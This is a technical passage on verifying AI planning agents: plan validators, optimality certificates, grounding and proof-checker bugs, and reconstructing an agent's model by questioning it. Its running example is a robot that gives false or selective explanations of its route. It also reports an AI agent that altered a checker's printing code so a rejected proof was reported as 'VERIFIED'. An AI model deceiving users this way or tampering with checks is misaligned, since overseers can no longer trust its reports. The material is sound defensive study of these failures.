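| Decide whether k true corrections can make the plan optimal in the user's model | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The last two entries are technical classes of hard problem. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer always has short evidence. Here the evidence would be a shorter plan, which anyone can check, but a "yes" may have no comparably short proof. A Σ₂ᵖ problem adds another layer of search, because the question becomes whether some set of corrections makes every shorter sequence of actions fail in the corrected model. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly.

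In practice, the search is often manageable. Sreedharan and Bercher made 100 test problems from four standard domains by changing five facts in the starting state. Blind breadth-first search solved all of them, with average times between about 2 and 50 seconds for each group of five related problems. It did well largely because the shortest explanations contained so few corrections, between 1 and 3.6 on average.

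These results mean that the agent has to do the difficult search for a short explanation, while the checker can test its truth with very little computation. Computing time therefore doesn't justify withholding the full list of differences. The main constraint is the reader's attention, so it makes more sense to give the user the short explanation and send the full list to an auditor, or to a program that runs the property tests.

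A minimally monotonic explanation is a possible compromise, because it leaves out only differences that could never overturn the plan. In the selective case no such explanation exists, because learning about the collapsed wall would always make the detour look worse. An agent required to supply one could not do so honestly. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan and colleagues took between 9 seconds and just over an hour to compute these explanations for twelve problems. A monotonic explanation would still omit the alarm, so it does not replace the property tests.

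### Where the checker gets M_A

All of these checks assume that the checker gets M_A from a source other than the agent giving the explanation. Otherwise, a robot that lies about door d could also supply a file that omits door d. The lie would pass the truth test, the full difference would look complete, and the plan would be optimal in the file. Such a file would be easy to make, because the persuasion process Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe already produces a model in which the agent's chosen plan is optimal.

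Getting a copy from the developer solves only part of the problem. The developer can publish the definition of the move action long before the robot enters the building, but the robot's sensors supply the entries for p1 and p2 on the day it enters. If the checker uses the original blueprint, on which both passages are clear, even the honest explanation fails the truth test. The checker needs the starting state as it stood when the robot made its plan, saved by a component that the explaining program cannot alter. It also needs evidence that the planner used that state.

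## What does an independent plan validator prove?

With a trustworthy copy of M_A, a checker can test the most basic claim in the robot's explanation, that its plan works. The checker can use a plan validator, a program that takes a domain model and a plan and reports whether the plan is valid. A validator doesn't search for a plan, so it can be far simpler than a planner, and people with no connection to the robot can write it.

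### Stepping through a plan

For plans whose actions have no duration, a validator works as follows:

1. Begin with the starting state.
2. Take the next action in the plan. Confirm that the domain model defines it and that it applies to objects of the right types.
3. Check every precondition against the current state. If one fails, reject the plan.
4. Remove the action's delete effects from the state, then put in its add effects.
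5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no actions are left.
6. Accept the plan if the goal holds in the final state. Otherwise, reject it.

For the detour E-U-F-P in M_A, the run looks like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Remove | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from E to U through w1 | Robot at E, w1 joins E and U, w1 clear: all hold | Robot at E | Robot at U |
| Move from U to F through w2 | Robot at U, w2 joins U and F, w2 clear: all hold | Robot at U | Robot at F |
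| Move from F to P through w3 | Robot at F, w3 joins F and P, w3 clear: all hold | Robot at F | Robot at P |

The robot is at P in the final state, so the plan is valid. The user's plan E-C-P fails at its second move because "clear p1" is not in the state.

The order within step 4 matters when an action deletes and adds the same fact. Suppose the model had a passage from the fan room back to itself. Moving along it would both delete and add "robot at F". If the validator deletes first, the robot is still in F afterwards, but if it adds first, the robot has no location and every later move fails.

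A validator can also add up the detour's costs to get 3, but this does not show whether a plan with a lower total cost exists.

### VAL

The best-known validator is VAL, which Derek Long and colleagues developed for the third International Planning Competition in 2002. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) report in *VAL* that it checked the several thousand plans the competitors' planners produced. Competitors also used it to debug their planners and find out what PDDL meant, since few people read a language's full formal definition but anyone can submit a plan and see whether it passes. Howey and colleagues add that even a planner with a proof of correctness needs this check, because the proof relies on its author's reading of PDDL.

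The version of VAL on the competition's website could handle actions with durations but had "no continuous effects yet", according to ICAPS's *Resources*. VAL splits an action with a duration into two instantaneous ones, at its start and its end, and adds any conditions that must hold in between, such as a passage staying clear while the robot is inside it. It rechecks these conditions after each action that happens between the start and the end.

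Continuous change is harder to check. Howey and colleagues were using VAL to help plan operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charge must never fall below a minimum. The charge rises and falls as the solar panels and instruments run, so VAL has to check the whole curve. One of their examples is the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for all times between t = 0 and t = 3. The expression equals 1 at t = 0 and 73 at t = 3, but −1 at t = 1, so a validator that checked only the endpoints would wrongly accept the condition.

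VAL therefore looks for the points where a curve crosses zero. Finding all of them is difficult for some functions, so the developers limited what VAL would accept. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) explains that VAL could guarantee a verdict if all continuous changes were linear. VAL could also guarantee one for other polynomial changes if no condition involved a power of t above two. By 2004 it could handle polynomials more generally and some exponential functions.

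By default, VAL reports only that a plan failed. A more detailed setting names the actions that failed, and VAL can also list what would have to change for each unmet precondition to hold. For the user's plan E-C-P, it would advise making "clear p1" true. VAL derives this from M_A and the user's plan without input from the robot, so the user gets an independent reason for the failure.

### Who checks the validator?

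VAL is a C++ program optimised for speed, which makes it hard to see whether its code follows the rules of PDDL. Patrik Haslum wrote a second validator, INVAL, in Common Lisp and aimed for simplicity. INVAL's documentation recommends using the two together. Users can be more confident in a verdict when both validators agree, and a disagreement means that one of them has a flaw or that PDDL itself is ambiguous.

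Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, tested both programs and found errors in each:

- VAL could accept a wrong plan because it treated some different facts as the same. An action that needed the fact P(OA, OB) could run in a state that contained only P(O, AOB). Both pairs of names spell "OAOB" when run together, which is presumably how the mix-up happened.
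- VAL sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action with no preconditions.
- VAL crashed on 111 problems from past planning competitions.
- INVAL could run forever if its type checker was on and the domain defined types in a circle, for example with robots as a kind of vehicle and vehicles as a kind of robot.

The first error is the most serious for anyone checking a robot's plan, because it can make the validator approve an impossible plan. Only the crashes showed up on the competition problems. Abdulaziz and Lammich found the other errors using problems from outside the competitions, so long use on standard problems is weak evidence that a validator is correct.

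Agreement between the two validators is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. Both accepted a problem file that listed a type of object without naming any objects of that type, which the PDDL grammar forbids. This mistake was harmless, but two validators could also share a harmful one.

Abdulaziz and Lammich proved a validator correct using Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing mathematical proofs, with a small core that checks every step. They first defined a valid plan in logic. The definition took 50 lines, compared with 163 lines of code for the same concept in INVAL and 224 in VAL, so people can inspect it more easily. They also tested the definition by proving theorems about it, including that a well-formed plan can never produce a fact about an undeclared object and that the definition fits an older account of planning by the logician Vladimir Lifschitz.

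They then wrote an efficient validator and proved that it matches the definition. For any problem P and plan π, the theorem is:

check_plan(P, π) succeeds ⟺ P is well-formed and π is a valid plan for P.

The left-to-right direction of the theorem rules out errors like confusing P(OA, OB) with P(O, AOB), and the right-to-left direction rules out rejecting valid plans.

The proof does not cover the parser, which reads the PDDL files, or the command-line interface, which passes the files on and displays the verdict. If the parser misread "clear w1" as "clear p1", the validator's verdict would be correct for a different building from the one the files describe. Users also have to trust Isabelle and the software that turns the verified algorithm into a running program. Even so, they have much less to inspect than with an unverified validator.

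Users lose little speed by choosing the verified validator. Abdulaziz and Lammich ran all three validators on plans from 27 competition domains, and in 24 of them the verified validator never took more than 0.12 seconds. Its slowest run took about 5 seconds, in a delivery domain called NoMystery, where INVAL took up to 50. VAL took at most 0.6 seconds there but crashed on 13 of the 50 plans. The verified validator supports only part of PDDL, which doesn't include durations but does cover most competition problems.

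### Durations and ambiguous rules

Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, built a verified validator for plans with durations. The standard definition of validity for such plans was close to a checking procedure, which made it long and hard to read. They wrote a simpler definition and proved it equivalent to a version that resembles the standard one. In their definition, two actions can start or end at the same instant only if neither changes a fact that the other's preconditions mention, and neither adds a fact that the other deletes.

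The standard definition also requires a fixed minimum gap between actions that interfere in this way, and in VAL the user sets its size. Suppose a plan opens a door one millisecond before the robot goes through it. If the user has set the gap to ten milliseconds, VAL rejects the plan. Abdulaziz and Koller's validator accepts it, because it allows any nonzero gap and calculates times as exact fractions. Both validators are working as designed, and the user's setting may even be the better choice for a real door, which will not open with millisecond precision.

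In tests on domains from the 2014 competition, the new validator always gave the same verdict as VAL. It was slower, but never took more than a second. The proof again does not cover the parser.

PDDL is also ambiguous about types in some cases. A designer can declare that an object is "either" of several types. If an action requires a robot or a person, and an object is declared as either a robot or a crate, PDDL does not settle whether the object qualifies. The verified validators accept an object only if the action allows every type it might have, so this object does not qualify because it might be a crate.

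The developer florian (2014) reported another case to the team behind Fast Downward, a widely used planner, in *generate error for duplicate actions in PDDL*. Fast Downward could produce plans for a domain with two actions of the same name, but neither VAL nor INVAL could confirm those plans. VAL seemed to use only the first of the two actions, while INVAL rejected the whole domain. In the building, the first "move" might require a clear passage and the second might let the robot push through rubble. A planner that used both would send the robot through the corridor, and VAL would reject its plan.

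A proof of correctness can't resolve such a disagreement, because it only shows that a validator follows its authors' reading of PDDL. The developer and the checker have to agree on a reading before the robot makes its plan. Otherwise, if one validator rejects the plan, the developer can look for another that accepts it.

### Are the bugs fixed?

Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs they found to the projects' bug trackers, but it is unclear whether anyone has fixed them. VAL's developers have fixed other bugs. For example, Derek Long sent back a corrected version after florian reported the problem with duplicate names.

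Other problems have lasted for years. In *validator uses too much memory*, jendrik (2017) found that VAL needed more than 4 gigabytes of memory for each of six large tasks about electricity networks. INVAL used much less memory on the one task he tried, but had not finished after 80 minutes. The memory problem was still on VAL's own list of issues in 2021. In *Use "Validate" if "validate" is not on the PATH*, florian (2023) mentioned that the Fast Downward team was recommending an older version of VAL. Fast Downward's *Build instructions* also recommend the older version, because of a bug in VAL that affects a domain from the 2018 competition. People who install the older version avoid that bug but miss any later fixes.

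*PDDL Plan Validator*, by Abdulaziz, Schäffeler and colleagues, offers the verified validators for download. These are the better choice for any domain model they support. For other models, a checker can run both VAL and INVAL where possible, and should record which versions it used.

### A valid plan with a false reason

A validator takes a model and a plan as input, but not the explanation. It therefore accepts the detour E-U-F-P as valid in M_A whether the robot truthfully blames the rubble, falsely denies that door d exists, hides the collapsed wall, or doesn't mention the alarm.

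The detour is valid in the user's model too, even before the robot explains anything. The user wants to know why the robot did not take the shorter route, and confirming that the detour is valid does not answer that.

The verdict also doesn't guarantee that the plan will work in the real building. In *Plan Simulator*, Schwartz (2025) asked Fast Downward's users for a program that simulates plans. The planning researcher Robert Goldman first suggested VAL, provided that nothing else changes the environment, the model describes every action perfectly, and the information about the situation is complete. A rescue robot in a damaged building can't count on any of these conditions.

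### Testing what the robot calls possible or impossible

A validator can test some explanations directly. If the robot says an action is possible or impossible, the checker can write a short plan containing that action and run it in M_A. The checker replaces the goal if necessary, so the verdict depends only on that action.

| What the robot says | Plan to test | Verdict in M_A | Result for the claim |
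|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't get into the corridor" | E-C, with C as the goal | Valid | False |
| "I can't go from the corridor to the pool through p1" | E-C-P through p1 | Invalid, "clear p1" is missing | True at that point in the plan |
| "I could have gone through p2" | E-C-P through p2 | Invalid, "clear p2" is missing | False for that route |
| "No route through the corridor reaches the pool" | Each corridor route the user suggests | Invalid each time | Not refuted, but not proved |

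This method catches the lie about door d even if the robot never mentions the door. The validator combines the entries for the door, the robot's position and the move action, and finds that the robot can enter the corridor.

The robot may also be right that an action is impossible but wrong about why. Suppose it says that it can't use p1 because the passage is locked. The plan E-C-P does fail, but VAL's advice lists the missing fact as "clear p1" and doesn't mention a lock. The checker should therefore compare the robot's reason with the precondition that failed.

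A second run can show whether the robot left out another obstacle on the same route. The checker adds "clear p1" to a copy of the starting state and tests E-C-P again. The plan now passes, so the blockage was the only obstacle on the route. If the plan had failed again, for example at a locked gate, the robot's reason would have been true but incomplete.

The validator helps less with omissions about other routes. In the selective case, it would accept the route E-U-P through the collapsed wall and report a cost of 2, which proves that the detour is not optimal, but only if someone suggested that route first.

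A validator also cannot check a planner's report that no plan exists, because there is no plan to step through. Abdulaziz and Kurz found in *Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* that a leading planner sometimes wrongly reports that a problem has no solution of a certain length.

### Plans from language models

Many planners search by stepping forward through states, applying the same rules as a validator, so validation is a second check on their plans. A language model writes its plan as text, with no guarantee that each action's preconditions hold, so validation may be the only check on that plan.

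Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used VAL in this way in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, first released in November 2025 and later updated with newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and gave each language model one attempt per task, without tools. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. Three conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task.

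The researchers also ran a version in which random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but it removes clues for a language model, such as the word "drive".

| System | Type | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner | 234 | 234 |
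| DecStar | Planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

On tasks with ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than any of the planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition. Several of the language models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. No one could reliably check a plan that long by eye, but a validator checks each step the same way it checks the three moves of the detour.

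The domain models in this study came from the competition. If a language model writes both the plan and the domain model, VAL can only check one against the other.

Passing VAL also does not mean these plans are efficient. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and Gemini's reasoning on the block-stacking tasks often followed a simple method of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. This method produces valid plans, but it can waste moves when some blocks are already in the right place.

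A valid plan also doesn't show how the model found it. Katz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that overlap between test problems and public examples can make language models look much better at planning than they are. Corrêa and colleagues wrote new tasks for this reason, but the domains were familiar. Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains in its reasoning, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Similar problems in its training data may have contributed to its success in those four. In the four domains it never identified, it still solved nearly all the tasks it had solved with ordinary names. The researchers could separate these cases only by reading the model's reasoning, because VAL gives the same verdict for a plan the model worked out and one it partly remembered.

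## How can the claim that no better plan exists be checked?

A user who doubts that the detour is the robot's best route can propose a foil and have a validator run it in M_A. If the foil is invalid, or costs at least as much as the robot's plan, it gives no reason to change the plan. If it is valid and costs less, the robot's plan is not optimal.

Each run checks one foil, so two runs rule out the two shorter routes on the user's original map, but not any route the user doesn't know about.

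Larger tasks have too many foils to check one by one. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, describe a task with n lights, each with its own switch. With 20 lights, there are more than two quintillion ways to press 19 different switches in some order, and each is a foil that leaves one light off. Nobody needs to try them, because each press turns on only one light, so 20 lights need 20 presses. A practical proof that no better plan exists needs a reason like this, which covers all the foils at once.

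### Why such proofs can be long

A planner can prove that a plan exists by producing one, and this proof is usually short. When it reports that no plan exists, or that no better plan exists, it has no plan to offer as proof.

Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, explain that a proof of either claim can be exponentially long unless NP equals PSPACE. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding whether a plan exists is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, so some planning tasks probably have no short proof of impossibility, though many others do, as the lights example shows.

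Organisers of planning competitions have had to check whether plans are optimal since 2004, when they introduced a permanent track for optimal planners. According to Mugdan and colleagues, the organisers worked out the lowest costs in advance with programs written for a single domain, or proved lower bounds by hand. Neither method suits a robot in a building that nobody has studied before. A checker could run a second optimal planner on M_A and compare the plans' costs, but both planners can make the same mistake.

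Researchers have therefore changed planners so that they write out a certificate, a proof that an independent program can check without repeating the search.

### Proving that no plan exists

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, introduced certificates for tasks that have no solution. The underlying idea is a set of states with three properties:

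1. The starting state is in the set.
2. No action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.
3. No goal state is in the set.

An agent that starts inside such a set can never leave it, so it can never reach the goal.

This can prove the claim that no route through the corridor reaches the pool, whereas a validator could only fail to refute it. Suppose the robot starts in the corridor, C, and has to reach the pool, P. A set containing only the starting state is enough for the proof. M_A records only ways toward the pool, and both ways onward are blocked, so the robot cannot move. The proof is complete because the robot is not at the pool in the starting state.

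For a large task, the planner describes the set of states with a logical formula instead of listing them. Eriksson and colleagues showed that many planning techniques can produce these certificates with only polynomial overhead, so the extra work does not grow exponentially.

### From "no plan" to "no cheaper plan"

Mugdan and colleagues produced the first certificates of optimality for planning tasks in general. One of their two methods proves that a plan is optimal by proving that a modified task has no solution. For example, to prove that no plan costs less than 3, they limit the agent to a total cost of 2 and prove that it can't reach the goal.

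The modified task for the building adds three facts: "spent 0", "spent 1" and "spent 2". Each move replaces one of these with the next, and a robot that has spent 2 cannot move again. The robot can reach only four states: at E having spent 0, at C or U having spent 1, and at F having spent 2. The robot is not at the pool in any of them, so the four states form a certificate that the modified task has no solution.

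This method can be extremely slow. In the task with n lights, a planner with a good heuristic (a rule for estimating the distance to the goal) finds the best plan after examining only n states. To certify the result, it has to examine 2ⁿ − 1 − n states of the modified task, which is more than a million for 20 lights. Mugdan and colleagues also point out that nothing verifies the translation into the modified task, so a bug there would go unnoticed.

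Their other method reasons directly about the cost that remains. The lower bound for a goal state is 0. For any other state, the planner takes each available action, adds the action's cost to the lower bound for the state it leads to, and keeps the smallest total. In the building, the calculation runs backwards from the pool:

- From F, the robot needs at least 1 more move.
- From U, it needs at least 2.
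- From C, the bound is infinite, because there is no way onward.
- From E, it needs at least 3, the smaller of 1 + 2 and 1 + ∞.

In practice, the rules apply to whole sets of states at once. In experiments by Mugdan and colleagues, checking these proofs took noticeable effort but was feasible, and every certificate from the planners they tested passed. However, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* that it is unclear how to apply the method, without repeating a large calculation for every state, to heuristics that work backwards from the goal.

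### Lower-bound certificates

Dold and colleagues proposed a more general format, the lower-bound certificate, which proves that no plan costs less than some number B. A validator confirms that the robot's plan is valid and adds up its cost. If the total is B, the certificate and the validator's result together prove that the plan is optimal. Helmert and Schindler (2026) recommend splitting the proof this way, first giving a plan of cost B and then proving that no plan costs less.

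The certificate contains a statement φ(s, c) about a state s and the cost c of reaching it. φ has to be an invariant, a statement that stays true whatever the agent does. The certificate also contains proofs of three lemmas:

1. **Initial state lemma:** φ(I, 0) is true, where I is the starting state.
2. **Inductivity lemma:** if φ(s, c) is true and action a leads from s to s′, then φ(s′, c + cost(a)) is true.
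3. **Goal lemma:** if φ(s, c) is true and s is a goal state, then c ≥ B.

To see why this is enough, suppose that some plan costs less than B. By the initial state lemma, φ is true before the plan begins. By the inductivity lemma, it is still true after each action, including the last. The plan ends in a goal state, so by the goal lemma its cost is at least B, which contradicts the assumption.

The planner writes everything as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. For example, "at the pool, the cost is at least 3" becomes

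cost + 3 × (1 − p) ≥ 3,

where p is 1 if the robot is at the pool and 0 if it is not. The cost is a number in binary, so its digits are also variables with the value 0 or 1. A program called VeriPB can check proofs in this form. Each step follows a simple rule, such as adding two inequalities, or assuming the opposite of a claim and working out forced values until they contradict each other.

Arithmetic of this kind can make a proof much shorter. For the lights, let xᵢ be 1 if light i is on and 0 otherwise. The inequality cost ≥ x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ can serve as φ. It is true at the start, when both sides are 0, and it stays true because each press adds 1 to the left side and at most 1 to the right. When all the lights are on, the cost is therefore at least n. With 20 lights, this one inequality covers the million states that the budget method would have to examine.

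### The proof for the building

To prove that the detour is optimal in M_A, the certificate needs B = 3. Let φ be true when all of the following hold:

- Every way is as it was at the start, so p1 and p2 are still blocked.
- If the robot is at C or U, the cost is at least 1.
- If the robot is at F, the cost is at least 2.
- If the robot is at P, the cost is at least 3.

The initial state lemma holds because the robot starts at E, where φ sets no minimum cost, and no way has changed.

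The checker verifies the inductivity lemma by going through every possible move. A move changes only the robot's position and leaves the ways as they were, so only the costs need checking.

| Move | Least cost before | Least cost after | φ requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| E to C through d | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E to U through w1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| U to F through w2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| F to P through w3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
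| C to P through p1 or p2 | Cannot run, blocked | – | – |

The goal lemma follows from the last part of φ, so every route to the pool in M_A has a cost of at least 3, including routes no one has considered.

In the selective case, M_A also contains the gap from U to P. The table then needs another row, for a move that starts at a cost of at least 1 and ends at a cost of at least 2. The inductivity lemma fails because φ requires 3 at the end of that move. No other φ would help, because a plan that costs 2 exists.

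A failed proof does not always mean that a better plan exists, since the planner may have written a bad proof. But the failed step can suggest a plan to check. Here that step is the move from U to P, which suggests the foil E-U-P, and a validator can confirm that this route works and costs 2.

Lower-bound certificates can also help when a plan is not optimal. If φ required a cost of only 2 at the pool, all three lemmas would hold in the selective case with B = 2. This would prove that the detour is at most one move longer than necessary, which may be enough for the user.

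### The proof has to be about M_A

Suppose the robot falsely explains that door d does not exist, and offers a proof that the detour is optimal on the user's corrected map. That map still shows p1 and p2 as clear, so the φ above would fail at the move from C to P. The robot can replace the part about C with "the robot is never at C". Without the door, no move leads to the corridor, so this stays true and all three lemmas hold. The proof is therefore valid, but only for a building without the door.

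Whenever an explanation makes the plan optimal on the user's corrected map, a proof that no better plan exists on that map is possible, so the proof adds nothing to the explanation.

| Case | Can the robot prove that no plan costs under 3 on the user's corrected map? | Can it prove this in M_A? |
|---|---|---|
| False (door d) | Yes | Yes |
| Selective (collapsed wall) | Yes | No |
| Silent side effect (alarm) | Yes | Yes |

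The robot's "never at C" proof fails when checked against M_A, because M_A contains an open door from E to C. But since the detour really is the best plan, the robot could instead supply a valid proof about M_A and still blame the door. The certificate proves only that the plan is optimal, so the truth test on the model update is needed to check the stated reason.

The certificate's contents can still provide a clue. In M_A the robot can reach the corridor at a cost of 1, and any valid φ has to allow for that, so the proof must rely on both passages being blocked. If the explanation cites the door instead, an auditor has good reason to ask why. The silent case provides no such clue, because the alarm need not appear in the proof.

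### How a planner writes the proof

Dold and colleagues showed how to add proof-writing to A*, the most common search method for optimal planning. A* keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored. For each one, it adds the cost so far, g, to a heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost, h, which must never exceed the true remaining cost. It repeatedly removes the state with the lowest total from the list and works out where each available action leads. When the state it removes is a goal state, it has found an optimal plan.

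The modified version keeps a log as it searches:

1. When A* takes state s off the list at cost g, it writes the entry "state s, at cost g or more".
2. For each action available in s, it writes a short proof that some entry covers the resulting state and cost.
3. For each state still on the list at the end, the heuristic supplies a smaller certificate, proving that no plan through that state costs less than B.
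4. A* does not know B until it finds a plan, so it uses placeholders and defines them at the end.

φ is then the statement that at least one of these entries is true. In the building, A* with a heuristic that always estimates 0 would explore E at cost 0, C and U at cost 1, F at cost 2 and P at cost 3. These are the same minimum costs as in the proof above. With a better heuristic, A* explores fewer states, but the heuristic has to justify the ones it ruled out.

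Dold and colleagues worked out these justifications for two heuristics. A pattern database ignores all but a few chosen facts and stores the exact distances in the resulting simpler task. The same invariant works for every state, so most of the proof has to appear only once. The maximum heuristic ignores the facts that actions delete, and estimates the cost of reaching several facts as the highest cost of reaching any one of them. It needs a new invariant for each state it evaluates.

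The check does not depend on A* or the heuristic being correct. If a bug made A* miss the gap from U to P, the log would contain no proof for that move, and the checker would reject the certificate.

Dold and colleagues proved that logging slows these searches by at most a constant factor, but they did not measure the slowdown, so its size in practice is unknown. In a related field, Philipp (2026) reports in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that writing proofs increased the running time of clingo, a solver for problems expressed as logical rules, by only about 16%. Proof size may be a bigger problem for planning, because the log has an entry for every state A* explores, and a hard task can require exploring millions.

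*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that a valid certificate rules out every plan with cost below B, and that a completed A* run yields a valid certificate. Language models wrote the proofs, and Isabelle checked them. The proofs do not cover certificate length, so they do not confirm the constant factor.

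*PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) presents a checker for VeriPB proofs that has itself been proved correct in Lean, another proof assistant. It can handle proofs with tens of thousands of steps, which is more than enough for the building but too few for a search through millions of states.

### Grounding

The certificates of Dold and colleagues apply to tasks without variables, but PDDL actions contain variables. Most planners therefore ground the task before searching, which means they replace the variables with actual objects. The move action in the building has variables for two rooms and a way. Five rooms and six ways give 150 combinations, of which only four can ever run. A good grounder discards the other 146 so that the planner never considers them.

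A bug in grounding can lead a checker to accept a false claim of optimality. Suppose that in the selective case the grounder wrongly discards the move through the gap. The planner then finds the detour and writes a correct proof that it is optimal in the grounded task. A checker that starts from the same grounded task accepts the proof, even though M_A contains a shorter route.

As a safeguard, the checker can ground the PDDL file itself and keep every combination. This is simple enough to get right and manageable for 150 moves, but a large task can have too many. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, 2026) describes another solution, a grounder that logs each step as it replaces variables and simplifies the result. A separate program then checks that the output is equivalent to the original. In the paper's experiments, checking took at most a small multiple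 of the grounding time.

Their grounder works on a restricted form of first-order logic, a general language for statements about objects, not on PDDL, so someone would have to adapt it before it could certify the grounding of a robot's domain model.

### Actions that take time

Wang and Abdulaziz extended certificates of unsolvability to tasks in which actions have durations and can overlap, such as mending fuses in a dark cellar while matches burn. They translate the task into timed automata, which are abstract machines with clocks, instead of modifying a planner. An existing program searches the possible behaviours of these machines and writes a certificate, which a verified checker tests.

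Like the budget method of Mugdan and colleagues, this approach relies on a translation, but its translation is much more complicated. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore proved it correct in Isabelle, closing gaps in earlier informal proofs. Users still have to trust the grounder, which also converts some durations to whole numbers. The method proves that a task has no solution, so it could support a robot's claim that it cannot reach the pool, but not a claim that its plan is the fastest.

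### Bugs in solvers and proof checkers

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Philipp had AI agents write new proof checkers and prove them correct, then used them to test existing tools. The tests found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers that could make them accept or report something false. None of these programs is a planner, and VeriPB is not among them, but the errors are of kinds that could affect planning too:

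- The checker lrat-check accepted "proofs" that a logical formula had no solution when it did have one. In some of these proofs, the decisive step had no justification at all.
- The checker drat-trim read the number −010 as −8, because it took the leading zero to mean base 8. It then found a contradiction that wasn't there.
- The solver clasp, which is part of clingo, reported that it had found the optimum when a better solution existed. The error affects only input in clasp's intermediate format that comes from sources other than clingo's usual grounder.
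- The solver Sundance ignored commands that cancel earlier assumptions. It then wrote a valid proof about a different problem from the one in its input.

Sundance accidentally made the same substitution as a robot that proves its plan optimal on the user's map. Philipp's remedy is to have the checker itself read the original problem and confirm that the proof is about it.

Philipp reported these errors to the tools' maintainers on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed their error and Sundance's maintainers were planning to fix theirs, but nobody had replied about drat-trim. Someone had already reported the lrat-check error and proposed a fix.

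The new checkers also need scrutiny. Separate agents wrote two checkers for most kinds of proof, so that a false certificate would have to pass both. But nearly all the agents used the same language model, so they might make the same mistakes. A person reviewed the specifications, which define what each checker has to prove, but no human read the code.

In one test, an AI agent altered the function that prints a checker's verdict. The altered program still passed verification, but when a certain setting was on, it rejected a false proof and then printed "VERIFIED". Philipp responded by locking the files that contain the printing code, so that any change to them raises an alarm.

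## Can questioning the agent expose a false explanation?

The truth test, the plan validator and the optimality certificate all require a copy of M_A. The checker may not have one, because the developer regards the model as a trade secret or the robot stores it in a form outsiders can't read. The checker can still question the robot, and if the answers are honest, a few hundred questions are often enough to work out the preconditions and effects of all its actions.

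### Asking what would happen

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) presents a program that reconstructs an agent's model by questioning it. The program uses only one kind of question, the plan-outcome query, which asks how many actions of a plan the agent could carry out before getting stuck, and which facts would then be true. The plan can start from any state the checker describes. An agent can answer by running the plan in a simulator, so it doesn't have to know what a precondition is.

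For example, the checker might describe a state in which the robot is at E, door d is clear and p1 is not, and ask about the plan E-C-P through p1. An agent with M_A's move action would answer that it could carry out one step, ending at C.

The program starts with the names of the agent's actions and a list of predicates the user understands. It treats the unknown model as a form to fill in. Each entry on the form belongs to one predicate, one action and one location, which is either the action's precondition or its effect. The program has to find the sign of each entry: positive, negative or absent. For the building's move action, the completed form looks like this:

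| Predicate | Sign in the precondition | Sign in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| robot-at ?from | Positive | Negative |
| robot-at ?to | Absent | Positive |
| joins ?w ?from ?to | Positive | Absent |
| joins ?w ?to ?from | Absent | Absent |
| clear ?w | Positive | Absent |

Three possible signs in each of two locations make nine combinations per row. Two are pointless, because adding a fact the action already requires, or deleting one it requires to be false, changes nothing. That leaves seven options per row, so the five rows allow 7⁵ = 16,807 versions of this action. Verma and colleagues point out that just two actions and five propositions allow 7¹⁰ models, or about 280 million.

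### Removing many models with one answer

To avoid testing these models one by one, the program starts with a blank form, takes one entry and tries each of the three signs. It then looks for a query on which two of the resulting candidates disagree.

Suppose the program has reached the entry for "clear ?w" in the precondition, and the robot has already said that it can go from E to U when w1 is clear. The program asks about the same move from a state that differs only in that w1 is not clear. If moving requires a clear way, the robot should complete no steps and stay at E. Otherwise it should complete one step and end up at U. The robot answers that it would stay at E. This rules out 12,005 of the 16,807 versions of the action, namely all those in which the entry is negative or absent.

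The program finds a query that distinguishes two candidates by merging them into one planning task whose goal is to reach a point where they disagree. Coulter and colleagues use a similar construction to compare two models that the checker can read. When a plan fails and several missing facts could be the cause, the program finds a similar state in which the action works and tests the differences one at a time.

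Verma and colleagues tested the program on agents with hidden models from ten competition domains. It needed 17 questions for Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, and 535 for the card game Freecell, the most of any domain. The plans in these questions had at most three actions. The researchers also tested FAMA, a program that learns from examples of behaviour it doesn't choose. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as it saw more examples, so it was hard to know when to stop adding them.

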